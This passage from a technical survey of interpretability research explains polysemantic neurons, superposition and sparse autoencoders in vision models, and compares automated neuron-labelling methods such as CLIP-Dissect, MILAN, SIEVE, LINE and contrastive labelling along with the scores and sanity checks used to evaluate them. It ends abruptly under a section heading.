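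A list of names isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Another of Mu and Andreas's units responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes, which seem unrelated, but the photographs all contain vertical rails. Their image collection had no label for vertical rails. To test whether the unit responds to the rails, one could erase them from a picture of a cradle and measure the activation. A similar test could strengthen the case that 4e:55 is polysemantic. If the unit were responding to two bright discs side by side, which could be eyes or headlights, a simple drawing of two discs should excite it.

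### More features than units

Polysemantic units make a network harder to follow. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Olah and colleagues observed how such mixing can arise in InceptionV1, where one unit detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. The team calls this superposition. The proposal is that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

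Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in very small networks. Two units have room for only two directions at right angles, but they can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1. The two activations are 1 and 0. The next layer estimates each feature's strength by multiplying the activations by the matching components of that feature's direction and adding the products, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so the network recovers all three strengths exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the estimates are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network detects both features at half their strength, an error known as interference.

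Interference does little harm if features rarely occur together. Two independent features that each appear in 1% of images appear together in only 0.01%. In the experiments, networks trained on common features represented only as many features as they had units. When the features were rare, the networks represented more features than units, despite the interference. Networks without the ReLU never did this. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of these results carry over to real networks.

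A unit can also be polysemantic without superposition. Rotating the activations of a snow unit and a tree unit, as in the Network Dissection experiments, gives two numbers that each depend on both snow and trees, but there are still only two features for two units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces current interest in polysemantic units to several teams' reports of vision units that respond to unrelated concepts.

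### When the top images show the less common subject

Top-activating images can completely leave out one of the subjects a unit responds to. Suppose that in a collection of 10,000 photographs, a unit has an activation of 10 on each of 100 photographs of subject A, 5 on each of 2,000 photographs of subject B, and zero on the rest.

The 50 top-activating images all show A, so a researcher who looked at them would label the unit "A". Class averages would suggest the same label, because A's average is twice B's. But A contributes 100 × 10 = 1,000 to the unit's total activation, and B contributes 2,000 × 5 = 10,000. A therefore accounts for 1,000/11,000, or about 9%.

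A unit's total activation can differ from its effect on the model. If the next layer only multiplies the activation by a weight, B also accounts for most of the effect. But if the next layer subtracts 6 then applies ReLU, A still produces a signal of 4 and B produces none, so "A" would be a good description of what the rest of the model receives from the unit.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng measured where the effect lies in a real network. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in accuracy and loss for each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then added up the sizes of these changes, ignoring whether they helped or harmed, and calculated how much of the total came from the photographs with the highest activations:

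| Photographs with the highest activation | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 | 77.5% | 84.6% |

The top 100 photographs matter about 7.6 times as much as the average photograph, but 98.5% of the effect still lies outside them.

The measurement doesn't show that the lower activations carry a second meaning. It ignores signs, so tiny changes that would cancel out over many photographs still add to the total. A unit that slightly disturbed the loss on every photograph would also have a widely spread effect. Individual units give clearer evidence. For example, unit 136 in the last group of layers has snow and skiing among its highest activations and dogs among its lower ones, and the older labelling methods that Oikarinen and Weng tested missed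 the dogs.

### Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Researchers have tried to improve labels for such units by making them longer. Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection to label units with logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", instead of single concepts. Their program starts with the best single concepts, adds one concept at a time, and keeps the ten best formulas at each length.

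For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one-concept formulas to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was inevitable, because the program can always keep a shorter formula if the longer ones are worse. A useful control would be to attach each unit's active regions to the wrong photographs and repeat the search. Only an increase larger than the control's would be evidence that the longer formulas describe the units better.

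Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 units and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. The 31% figure may be too low, because the formulas describe only the top 0.5% of activations. In the example with A and B, that cut-off leaves 50 photographs, all of A, so no formula would include B.

The search can also miss the best formula. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 100 pixels that show white cats, in a collection with 5,000 cat pixels and 10,000 white pixels. "Cat" scores 0.02 and "white" scores 0.01, but "cat AND white" scores 1. If ten other concepts score above 0.02, the program drops both words before it can combine them. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* presents a search that always finds the highest-scoring formula of the permitted form. When concepts overlapped, 10–40%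 of the formulas from the earlier kind of search were not the best.

The formulas did predict some effects of editing images. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole", and recolouring the water blue changed the model's answer to "grotto". Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room".

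These are chosen examples, and each edit also changes many other units. Recolouring the water had the same effect in several other networks, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one unit. To test the unit's role, a researcher could edit the picture while holding the unit at its original activation. If the network's answer no longer changed, the unit would be responsible. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof.

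### One formula for each range of activation

La Rosa and colleagues label several ranges of a unit's activation separately. They choose the ranges by clustering the unit's non-zero activations by value. Their program takes the lowest and highest values in each cluster as the limits of a range and searches for the best formula for that range. In the example, it would put the activations of 5 and 10 in different clusters and label one "B" and the other "A".

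This works well only if the unit's different subjects produce activations in different ranges. If A and B both gave activations between 4 and 10, every cluster would contain both, and the program would have to join them with OR.

La Rosa and colleagues recommend judging a formula by several measures, because a longer formula can raise the IoU artificially. Activation coverage is the share of the active region that matches the formula. If a unit's activation is in the chosen range on 100 pixels and 80 of them match the formula, coverage is 80%, regardless of how many pixels match elsewhere. Another measure, label masking, tests tuning by hiding everything in the image except the regions that match the formula and checking whether the unit's activations in the chosen range keep the same pattern.

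The drawback is that the result is long. Oikarinen and Weng point out that five clusters with three concepts each give a reader 15 concepts that interact in complicated ways.

### Weighted sums and simulation scores

Oikarinen and Weng use a weighted sum of concepts instead. The label for the example unit would be "10 × A + 5 × B", which preserves the difference in strength that "A OR B" loses. Their program estimates the probability that each concept is present in each photograph, either from existing labels or with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. It then finds a sum of at most ten concepts that predicts the unit's activation over its whole range.

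To score a label, they use a second SigLIP model to predict the unit's activation on new photographs from the label alone. This is called simulation. They then calculate how well the simulated activations correlate with the real ones. They also insert the simulated activations into the network and measure how much the loss changes for each photograph:

ablation score = 1 − (change in loss with simulated activations) / (change in loss with the average activation)

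A perfect simulation scores 1, and a simulation no better than the unit's average scores 0. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Label | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| *CLIP-Dissect* | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, concepts from existing labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, concepts from SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The weighted sums are better, but they still leave most of the units' behaviour unexplained. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activation. An ablation score of 0.073 means the simulated activations disturbed the losses about 93% as much as a constant did. In ViT-L/32, a large vision transformer, the correlation was only 0.22.

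SigLIP might have an advantage because related models both wrote and tested the labels. Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test with a simulator from a different model family, and SigLIP's labels still did better than existing ones.

Even a perfect weighted sum, such as 10 × A + 5 × B, would describe only the unit's tuning, not whether later layers use the unit to recognise A, B or both. Setting the unit to zero removes both signals at once, so the result may be hard to interpret.

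### How a sparse autoencoder finds new parts to label

Sparse autoencoders avoid long labels by changing what gets labelled. An SAE takes the list of activations h from one layer of a trained model and computes a much longer list, f, in which most entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild h from f:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The vision model stays fixed. Training adjusts only the SAE's own weights, W_e and W_d, and constants, b_e and b_d, to minimise

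‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second term, the sparsity penalty, favours explanations that use few features at low strengths. Each column of W_d is the direction that one feature contributes.

For example, suppose two units have activations of 3 and 4. The SAE could rebuild them from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. If it also has the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild them with one feature of strength 5. Both solutions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. If cars usually produce this mixture of activations, the new feature may respond to cars even though neither unit responds only to cars.

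The penalty also makes the strengths too low. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

After training the SAE, a researcher can treat each feature as a unit and compute the same simple statistics for it. For instance, an SAE might divide 4e:55's responses among a feature for cat faces, another for car fronts and a third for cats' legs.

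### Curve detectors and continuous concepts

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a good test case because researchers had already studied them closely. In 2024, Gorton applied SAEs to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that were not apparent from single units.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, question whether curve detectors for different orientations should be separate features. A curve's orientation varies continuously. If the network represents an orientation θ by the two numbers cos θ and sin θ, the orientations form a circle, and a curve detector responds to activations near one point on it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could divide the same circle into ten detectors or fifty, so finding more detectors might show only that the SAE had the capacity for them.

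To allow for such concepts, Fel and colleagues group directions into blocks and penalise the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions. They first tested this on artificial data made by adding together circles, spheres and other known shapes. The three versions of their method recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. This comparison favours blocks because the artificial data matched the assumption behind the method. In a fairer test on real activations from DINOv3, a vision transformer, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did, and most of the recovered concepts had two to four dimensions.

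Research on InceptionV1 found that the known curve detectors all read from one continuous set of activations. The number of labels like "responds to curves at 45 degrees" therefore depends partly on the choice of method, though such a label can still be correct.

The team also moved the activations of SDXL, an image generator, along some of the continuous sets they had found. This gave them interpretable control over the generated pictures, so these sets can affect the output. As with the door units in the earlier generator experiments, this does not show whether the model relies on the same activations when nobody intervenes.

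### Matched features that never activate

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by whether its features point in the right directions. Bal's July 2026 audit, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether a feature that matches a known direction also has the expected effect. Bal used toy models because their true features are known exactly. The main model compressed 32 artificial features into eight numbers and learned to represent 22 of the features well.

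Bal trained TopK SAEs on these numbers and counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. For each match, Bal set the SAE feature to zero on inputs that contained only the true feature and measured the effect on the output. In a second test, Bal switched the SAE feature on when the true feature was absent.

| | Well-trained SAE | Deliberately poor SAE |
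|---|---|---|
| True features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the SAE feature never activated | 2 | 3 |

Removing a feature that never activates changes nothing, so those matches failed the first test completely. The paper's abstract gives a much higher failure rate for recovered features in the poor SAE, up to 77%. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 best matches never activated, but only one of those 17 had reached the 0.90 threshold, so the counts in the table are a better guide.

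The failures in the table occurred because the toy model stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the SAE learned one feature for both. When the first true feature is present with strength 3, the SAE feature's activation is 3, but when the second is present at the same strength, the value before ReLU is −3 and the activation is 0. The SAE feature's cosine similarity with the second feature is −1, which counts as a perfect match if the sign is ignored. Requiring a positive cosine similarity would have excluded these matches.

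Forcing the SAE feature to a negative value produced the second true feature, with little effect on the others. Bal concludes that a feature can be useless for monitoring a model but useful for steering it. The conclusion is right for this toy model, but the steering relied on a negative value, which the SAE can never produce because of its ReLU.

Bal also checked an SAE for the language model GPT-2 on 83 concepts, using a looser threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match that met the threshold, and one of the seven matching features never activated. At the median, removing a matched feature affected its own concept 1.6 times as much as other concepts, compared with 134 times in the well-trained toy SAE. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. That feature may be polysemantic, or the estimated directions for those concepts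 may be poor. These results come from a language model and a handful of matches, so they don't establish a failure rate for vision models.

Bal cites SAEBench, a 2025 comparison of more than 200 SAEs for language models, which also found that improvements on easily computed measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance.

### Errors that a better unit doesn't remove

If an SAE separates A from B, the top images of the new B feature will show B. A label based on simple image statistics can then be right about B, even though B did not appear among the original unit's top images. This is an improvement, but the other problems with such labels remain.

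If green and fine texture always occurred together in the training photographs, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would learn one feature for both, even if the model represented them separately. Suppose the model represents them by the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and grass activates both with strength 1. An SAE with a feature for each would incur a penalty of 2, the sum of the two strengths. A single feature in the combined direction, (0.71, 0.71), would need a strength of only 1.41, so the penalty would be smaller. Researchers would still need photographs of brown grass and green walls, both to train the SAE and to test its labels.

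Labels for SAE features also describe only what the features respond to, until someone intervenes to test their effect on the model's output. To test whether a feature supports the class "sheep", a researcher can subtract its contribution from the layer's activations and leave everything else unchanged. Replacing the activations with the SAE's full reconstruction would be a worse test, because reconstruction error could also change the sheep score.

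SAEs therefore remove one important source of error, but they don't make labels based on simple image statistics reliable in general. To measure how much SAEs help, researchers could label both the units and the SAE features of one vision model from their top images, use each label to predict which class's accuracy would fall most after an ablation, and compare the success rates. Zhou and colleagues' classifier, which used the selectivity of AlexNet's units, was right for about 38% of them, which provides a baseline for SAE features.

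## Labels written by vision-language models

Vision-language models can score how well any phrase fits an image, so they can label units without the images with outlined objects that Network Dissection needs. Researchers have used them to choose, write and test unit labels.

### How CLIP-Dissect names a unit

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, that each output a vector. Training pulls together the vectors of an image and its own caption and pushes apart those of mismatched pairs. The dot product of two vectors then scores how well a text fits an image. *CLIP-Dissect* turns these scores into a label in three steps:

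1. Run a set of photographs and a list of words through CLIP, and record the match score for every photograph and word.
2. Run the same photographs through the vision model, and record the unit's average activation on each.
3. Give the unit the word whose match scores agree best with its activations.

The result depends heavily on how the program measures agreement in the third step. Cosine similarity does badly, probably because it gives too much weight to photographs that barely excite the unit. A better measure considers only the set B of top-activating photographs:

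score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

Here p(t | B) is the product of the probabilities that CLIP assigns to the word t for each photograph in B. The term p(t) is the average of that product over all units in the layer, using each unit's own top photographs. The parameter λ sets how strongly the program penalises words that would suit almost any unit.

Suppose B contains two photographs and λ is 1. CLIP gives "outdoors" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, for a product of 0.30, and "grass" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, for a product of 0.12. If the layer's average is 0.25 for "outdoors" and 0.01 for "grass", then "outdoors" scores log(0.30/0.25) = 0.18 and "grass" scores log(0.12/0.01) = 2.48. The unit is labeled "grass", although "outdoors" fits its photographs better.

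The version the paper recommends uses the top 100 photographs and gives the highest-ranked ones slightly more weight. The paper tested it on the final layer of a ResNet-50, where the right label for each unit is the name of its class. It picked the correct name from the 1,000 class names for 95.0% of units, compared with 15.9% for cosine similarity. Its accuracy fell to 46.2% when the tiny photographs of CIFAR-100 replaced ImageNet's.

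Using photographs from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, the program still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It labelled heron units correctly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. The program can do this because it picks the word that best matches the top photographs, even if the match is poor. This helps in the final layer, where the correct labels are known, but for a hidden unit it makes a good label hard to tell from a chance resemblance. The authors judged the labels a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units.

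*CLIP-Dissect* labelled five layers of ResNet-50, or 3,904 units, in 3 minutes and 50 seconds on one GPU, about 0.06 seconds per unit. Network Dissection needed more than four hours. One trade-off is that *CLIP-Dissect* averages each activation map, which discards where in the picture the unit responds. For the grass unit, "sheep", "pasture" and "lawn" would score almost equally.

### Models that write descriptions and run experiments

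*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which generates its own phrases instead of choosing from a list. People described the images that most activate each of many units, and a model trained on these descriptions writes similar ones for new units. MILAN selects a description that is likely for the unit's images but unlikely in general. The formula above makes the same trade-off, but MILAN needs two trained models to estimate the probabilities.

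In *CLIP-Dissect*'s comparison, MILAN's descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too general. For example, one version labeled a bus unit "vehicles". MILAN took 55 minutes and 30 seconds to describe the same five layers, or about 0.85 seconds per unit.

MAIA, from *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), also tests its labels. It gives a vision-language model tools for finding a unit's top-activating images, generating new images and editing existing ones. The model proposes a label, runs an experiment, reads the activations and revises the label. For the grass unit, it could test images of a green wall, a brown meadow and a sheep on a road. But the model has to choose these images itself, and if it never tests a green wall, the label "detects green" may pass every test it runs.

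### What the usual scores measure

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, define three common scores for a finished label:

- *Activation on generated images.* An image generator draws pictures from the label. The score is the unit's average activation on them, divided by its highest activation on any real photograph. If the grass unit averages 4 on generated pastures and its maximum is 10, "pasture" scores 0.4.
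- *Separation from random images.* This is the AUROC for telling the generated pictures from random photographs by the unit's activation.
- *Correlation with a text-match score.* This is the simulation test used for weighted sums of concepts, which correlates SigLIP's scores for the label with the unit's activations on real photographs.

All three test a unit's tuning, not its causal role. The generated images also don't reliably separate rival tuning labels. A generator asked for "sheep" will usually put them on grass, so the label "sheep" could score well for a unit that responds to grass but not to sheep.

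### Two sanity checks

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* writes each score as a function of two lists, one with the unit's activation on each image and the other with how well the label fits each image. Researchers can then test a score by damaging a correct label and checking whether the score falls.

The missing-labels check removes the label from a random half of the images that carry it, much as if "dog" had become "poodle". The extra-labels check adds the label to random images until twice as many carry it, as if "dog" had become "animal". To pass, a score must fall for more than 90% of units in both checks, with real units and with simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The table shows some of the results for real units:

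| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were extra |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all images | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Share of highly activating images that fit the label | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of images fitting the label that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Separation of images that fit the label from the rest | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
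| Correlation, with half the images taken from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |

Besides correlation and IoU, only cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision–recall curve passed. The measure used in CLIP-Dissect passed with some settings and failed with others, so its result was inconclusive.

Most failures happen when the concept is rare. Suppose a unit is equally active on the 10 dogs in a collection of 10,000 photographs and inactive on the rest, and 5 of the dogs are poodles. The label "dog" separates the active photographs from the rest perfectly and scores 1. "Poodle" scores 0.99975, because the unit is more active on each poodle photograph than on 9,990 of the 9,995 non-poodle photographs and equally active on the other five. That drop is smaller than the 0.001 the check requires. Correlation falls from 1 to 0.71, and IoU from 1 to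 0.5.

Scores that compare generated images with random ones favour labels that are too narrow. The paper attributes this to the generated images, which never cover everything that excites the unit. It classes MAIA's own evaluation as a variant of the difference in average activation, so that evaluation has a similar weakness.

A second experiment used units whose function is known, such as those in the final layer, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0, correlation scored 0.88, separation 0.76, and the difference in average activation 0.70.

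Passing both checks is a minimum requirement, as the paper says. Randomly damaging a label doesn't reproduce the effect of a confound, such as the grass that appears in most pictures of sheep.

### When a label survives new photographs

A label also depends on which photographs the researcher happened to use. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2025) works out when that matters. It treats the label as the winner of a contest: the program scores every candidate on a sample of photographs and keeps the best. If the photographs are independent draws from the population of interest and the list of candidates is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ the winner's true score is within 2r of the best available. For a score that counts how often the unit and the label agree,

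r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

where |C| is the number of candidates and n is the number of photographs. With 50,000 photographs, 20,000 words and δ = 0.05, r is 0.012, so the winner is at most 0.023 worse than the best word.

For IoU, n counts only the photographs that excite the unit or show the concept. If there are 500 of these, 2r rises to 0.23, which is larger than most differences between labels. A rare concept therefore needs a much bigger collection. In either case, the guarantee applies only to comparisons between the winner and other words on the list, all of which may be wrong.

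The paper also offers a practical test, which draws a new sample of the same size from the photographs, allowing repeats, and labels the unit again. After 100 rounds, the test counts how often each label was chosen. It then collects labels, starting with the most frequent, until together they account for at least 95 of the rounds.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect: rounds won by the most frequent label | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
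| Network Dissection: rounds won by the most frequent label | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of rounds | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Network Dissection: labels needed to cover 90% of rounds | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Over repeated rounds of labelling, CLIP-Dissect gives a typical unit in ViT-B/16, the Base vision transformer, its most common label only about half the time. Some of this instability may be harmless, because a switch between near-synonyms counts as a change of label. There is little reason to skip this check, since the program can reuse the recorded activations, and 100 rounds added only about 30% to CLIP-Dissect's running time in one test.

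The paper's guarantee that the collected set contains the right label should be treated with more caution, because it assumes that the right label is on the list and beats every other label by a fixed margin. It also treats the 100 rounds as independent, although they all reuse the same photographs.

### SIEVE: discarding labels that fail

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, build a test into the labelling itself. Their method, SIEVE, has three stages:

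1. *Select.* Keep a unit only if its 99th-percentile activation is more than 10 times its median, which suggests a clear preference. Take its top 20 images.
2. *Hypothesise.* Crop each image to the region where the unit responds most, group similar crops, and let CLIP choose two phrases for each group.
3. *Verify.* Generate images from each phrase and compute the activation rate, the share of them that excite the unit more than 99% of real photographs do.

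The check separated two phrases that came from the top images of one ResNet-18 unit. "Small round beards" had an activation rate of 0.26, and "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98.

On ResNet-50, SIEVE's average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. Nearly half of that lead comes from SIEVE's verification stage, without which its average was 72.9%. This stage discards every phrase with a rate below the initial average, and SIEVE then averages the rest. If four phrases have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.6. Dropping the last two raises it to 0.85 without improving any label. SIEVE also skips units without a clear preference, which are probably harder to label.

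In the final layer, labels can be compared with the known class names. The two methods scored almost the same on this comparison, with text similarities of 0.791 and 0.787. SIEVE's results therefore support testing labels more than they support its way of proposing them. The test is also biased, because it uses the activation rate. This is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit, a score that failed the missing-labels check.

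### LINE: searching for a better label

*LINE* searches for stronger labels instead of discarding weak ones. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit most and five chosen at random. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes a new label based on their scores. An image generator then generates five images of the new label, and the unit's average activation on them is the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a final label that summarises the best three.

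For one unit in a ResNet-50, the search began with "pool table", which scored 0.88, and "dumbbell", which scored 0.72. In the third round the language model suggested "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the unit's label. But later rounds stayed with gym equipment, so the search didn't establish whether the unit responds separately to pool tables.

| | Separation | Difference in average activation | Correlation |
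|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE, choosing only from the starting labels | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |

These scores are averages over six networks, and the middle column is in standard deviations of the unit's activation on ordinary photographs. LINE does best on every score, but it searches for labels whose generated pictures strongly activate the unit, and such labels score well on separation and the difference in average activation. The tests also used the same image generator as the search. When the team gave LINE a different generator, separation fell slightly, to 0.93.

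Correlation uses only real photographs, and it is the only one of the three scores that passed both sanity checks. The language model's search raised the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047, and a correlation of 0.047 accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in activation. For CLIP-Dissect's labels on the same layer of ResNet-50, the LINE experiments found a correlation of 0.033, while Bouanani and colleagues report 0.208. The two teams chose units and word lists differently, and either choice could affect the result, so correlations from different papers are not comparable.

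The search is also slow. LINE took between 381 and 534 seconds per unit on data-centre GPUs. In two networks where the team timed each stage, generating images took 88% of the time. At 381 seconds each, labelling the 36,864 feed-forward units of a Base vision transformer would take one GPU more than five months. CLIP-Dissect would need a little over half an hour at the speed reported for ResNet-50.

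### Removing the named object from a photograph

The volcano and steam-train experiments in *LINE* go further by editing real photographs. They use the image-editing model Qwen-Image-Edit to remove the named object while leaving most of the scene in place.

The image editor sometimes fails to remove the object or alters something unrelated, so a person has to inspect the results. For one unit, most of the removals worked, but the activation rose in one of six photographs. The edited picture can also differ in resolution from the original, which may itself lower the activation, and the team observed this when they edited more images. It can therefore be unclear whether a test failed because the label was wrong or because of the editing.

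The same doubt applies to a successful test, because editing artefacts could cause part of the drop in activation. Removing an unrelated object of similar size from the same photograph would measure this effect. For example, if removing a volcano lowers the activation from 8 to 2 and removing a cloud lowers it to 5, artefacts could explain half of the drop.

### Contrastive labelling

Contrastive labelling looks for existing photographs without the suspected cause, rather than creating them by editing. For each of a unit's top 30 images, Bouanani and colleagues use CLIP to find the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below its average. They then show both sets to a vision-language model and ask what appears in the first but not in the second.

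They use the same pairs to choose among candidate labels. If u is CLIP's vector for a top image and w is its vector for the matching weak image, both of length 1, they replace u with

v = u − γ (u · w) w

which removes some or all of what the two images share. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much.

Suppose a top image shows a spider on a web, with u = (0.8, 0.6), where the first number stands for "spider" and the second for "web". The matching weak image shows only a spider, so w = (1, 0). Before the subtraction, "spider" scores higher. With γ = 1, the subtraction gives v = (0, 0.6), so "web" scores higher. In the experiments, other methods labeled one such unit "spider" or "garden spider", while the contrastive method labeled it "spider web". One of the unit's top images showed a web with no spider, which supports that label.

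Subtracting too much can remove part of the concept a unit responds to. For a unit that responds to elephants, the weak images showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting what they shared with the elephant images removed the animal concept, and the label became "elephant tree", a plant. Setting γ to 0.5 gave "African elephant". In a model for diagnosing skin lesions, the top and weak images were so similar (0.96 on average) that full subtraction did worse than CLIP-Dissect.

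With the same list of candidate labels, activation on generated images for ResNet-50 units was 34.4% of the maximum with contrastive labelling and 31.1% with CLIP-Dissect. Across ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and two sparse autoencoders, contrastive labelling raised separation from 0.84 to 0.87, but correlation only from 0.237 to 0.242. Linear explanations, which are weighted sums of concepts, reached a higher correlation of 0.276. The scores based on generated images reward narrow labels, and contrastive labels tend to be narrower, so the gain in accuracy may be smaller than those scores suggest.

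The idea is well suited to detecting confounds. If a photograph of a smooth green wall left the grass unit inactive, that would be evidence against the label "detects green". But this test only works if the collection contains such a photograph and CLIP scores it as similar to a meadow.

### Labels that chose which units to remove

Few experiments on these methods use a label to predict an effect on the output, and the main evaluations of LINE and contrastive labelling do not remove any units.

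Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to choose which units to remove from an image classifier. The classifier had learned to rely on printed text because text in its training images was correlated with the class. They removed units described as responding to text, and the classifier became more robust. As with the tree units in the church generator, the labels came before the test and correctly predicted the effect of removing the units as a group. The team also compared the importance of units described in terms of categories, attributes and relations, but that comparison doesn't test which answers the units affect.

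Ji and colleagues found that unit 39 in a ResNet-50 responds mainly to cats' eyes, and that removing it reduced accuracy mostly on cats and related animals. They saw a similar pattern in a vision transformer. These examples don't show how often a unit's label would predict which class loses the most accuracy when the unit is removed.

The weights from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 allow a broader test without removing any units. Each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so if a unit has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.2 to "sheep", setting that activation to zero lowers the sheep score by 0.6. *CLIP-Dissect* compared all of these roughly 2 million weights with the similarity in meaning between the unit's label and the class name. The correlation was 0.120 overall and 0.258 among the 50,000 largest weights.

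Labels chosen only from tuning therefore carry a little information about a unit's direct effect on the output. The correlation of 0.120 accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in the weights, so the label "sheep" on one of these units is a weak guide to how strongly the unit raises the sheep score. Wrong labels and a crude measure of word similarity may hide a closer relationship.

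## How far human raters and competing measures agree

Many of the labels described so far depend on human judgement. One person sorted the images in the study of curve detectors, and *CLIP-Dissect*'s developers rated its labels themselves. Neither check shows whether other people would have agreed.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree often without looking at any images. Suppose each calls 90% of units "texture" and the rest "shape", choosing at random. Both say "texture" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of units and "shape" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%.

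Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 0 for the random raters, 1 for perfect agreement, and negative for raters who agree less often than chance. (Fleiss' kappa, used above for shapes and textures, extends the idea to more than two raters.)

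Kappa depends on how common each label is. If both raters called 90% of units "texture" and agreed on 90% of all units, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44. If they used the two labels equally often, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Kappa also requires a fixed list of labels, so researchers who let people write their own descriptions need a different measure.

### Crowd ratings of Network Dissection labels

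Bau and colleagues paid people online to check Network Dissection's labels for an AlexNet trained on scenes. Raters saw 15 images per unit, with the most activating regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. The team kept a unit only if raters accepted a description people had written for it in an earlier study. A second group of raters then judged the same descriptions to provide a standard for comparison.

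| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units kept | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human descriptions accepted again | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The program came much closer to the human standard in the fifth layer than in the first. Bau and colleagues attribute the first layer's poor result to their list of concepts, which had too few colours and textures. The result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that early units are the easiest to describe.

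These percentages apply only to units that people had already managed to describe. Of all units, raters accepted the program's label for at least 22% in the first layer and 54% in the fifth. The true figures could be higher, because some of the excluded units may also have had good labels.

None of the percentages is corrected for chance. A rater who accepts any plausible phrase would raise them all. Showing raters each unit's images with a label from another unit would reveal how often this happens.

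### Agreement about covered photographs

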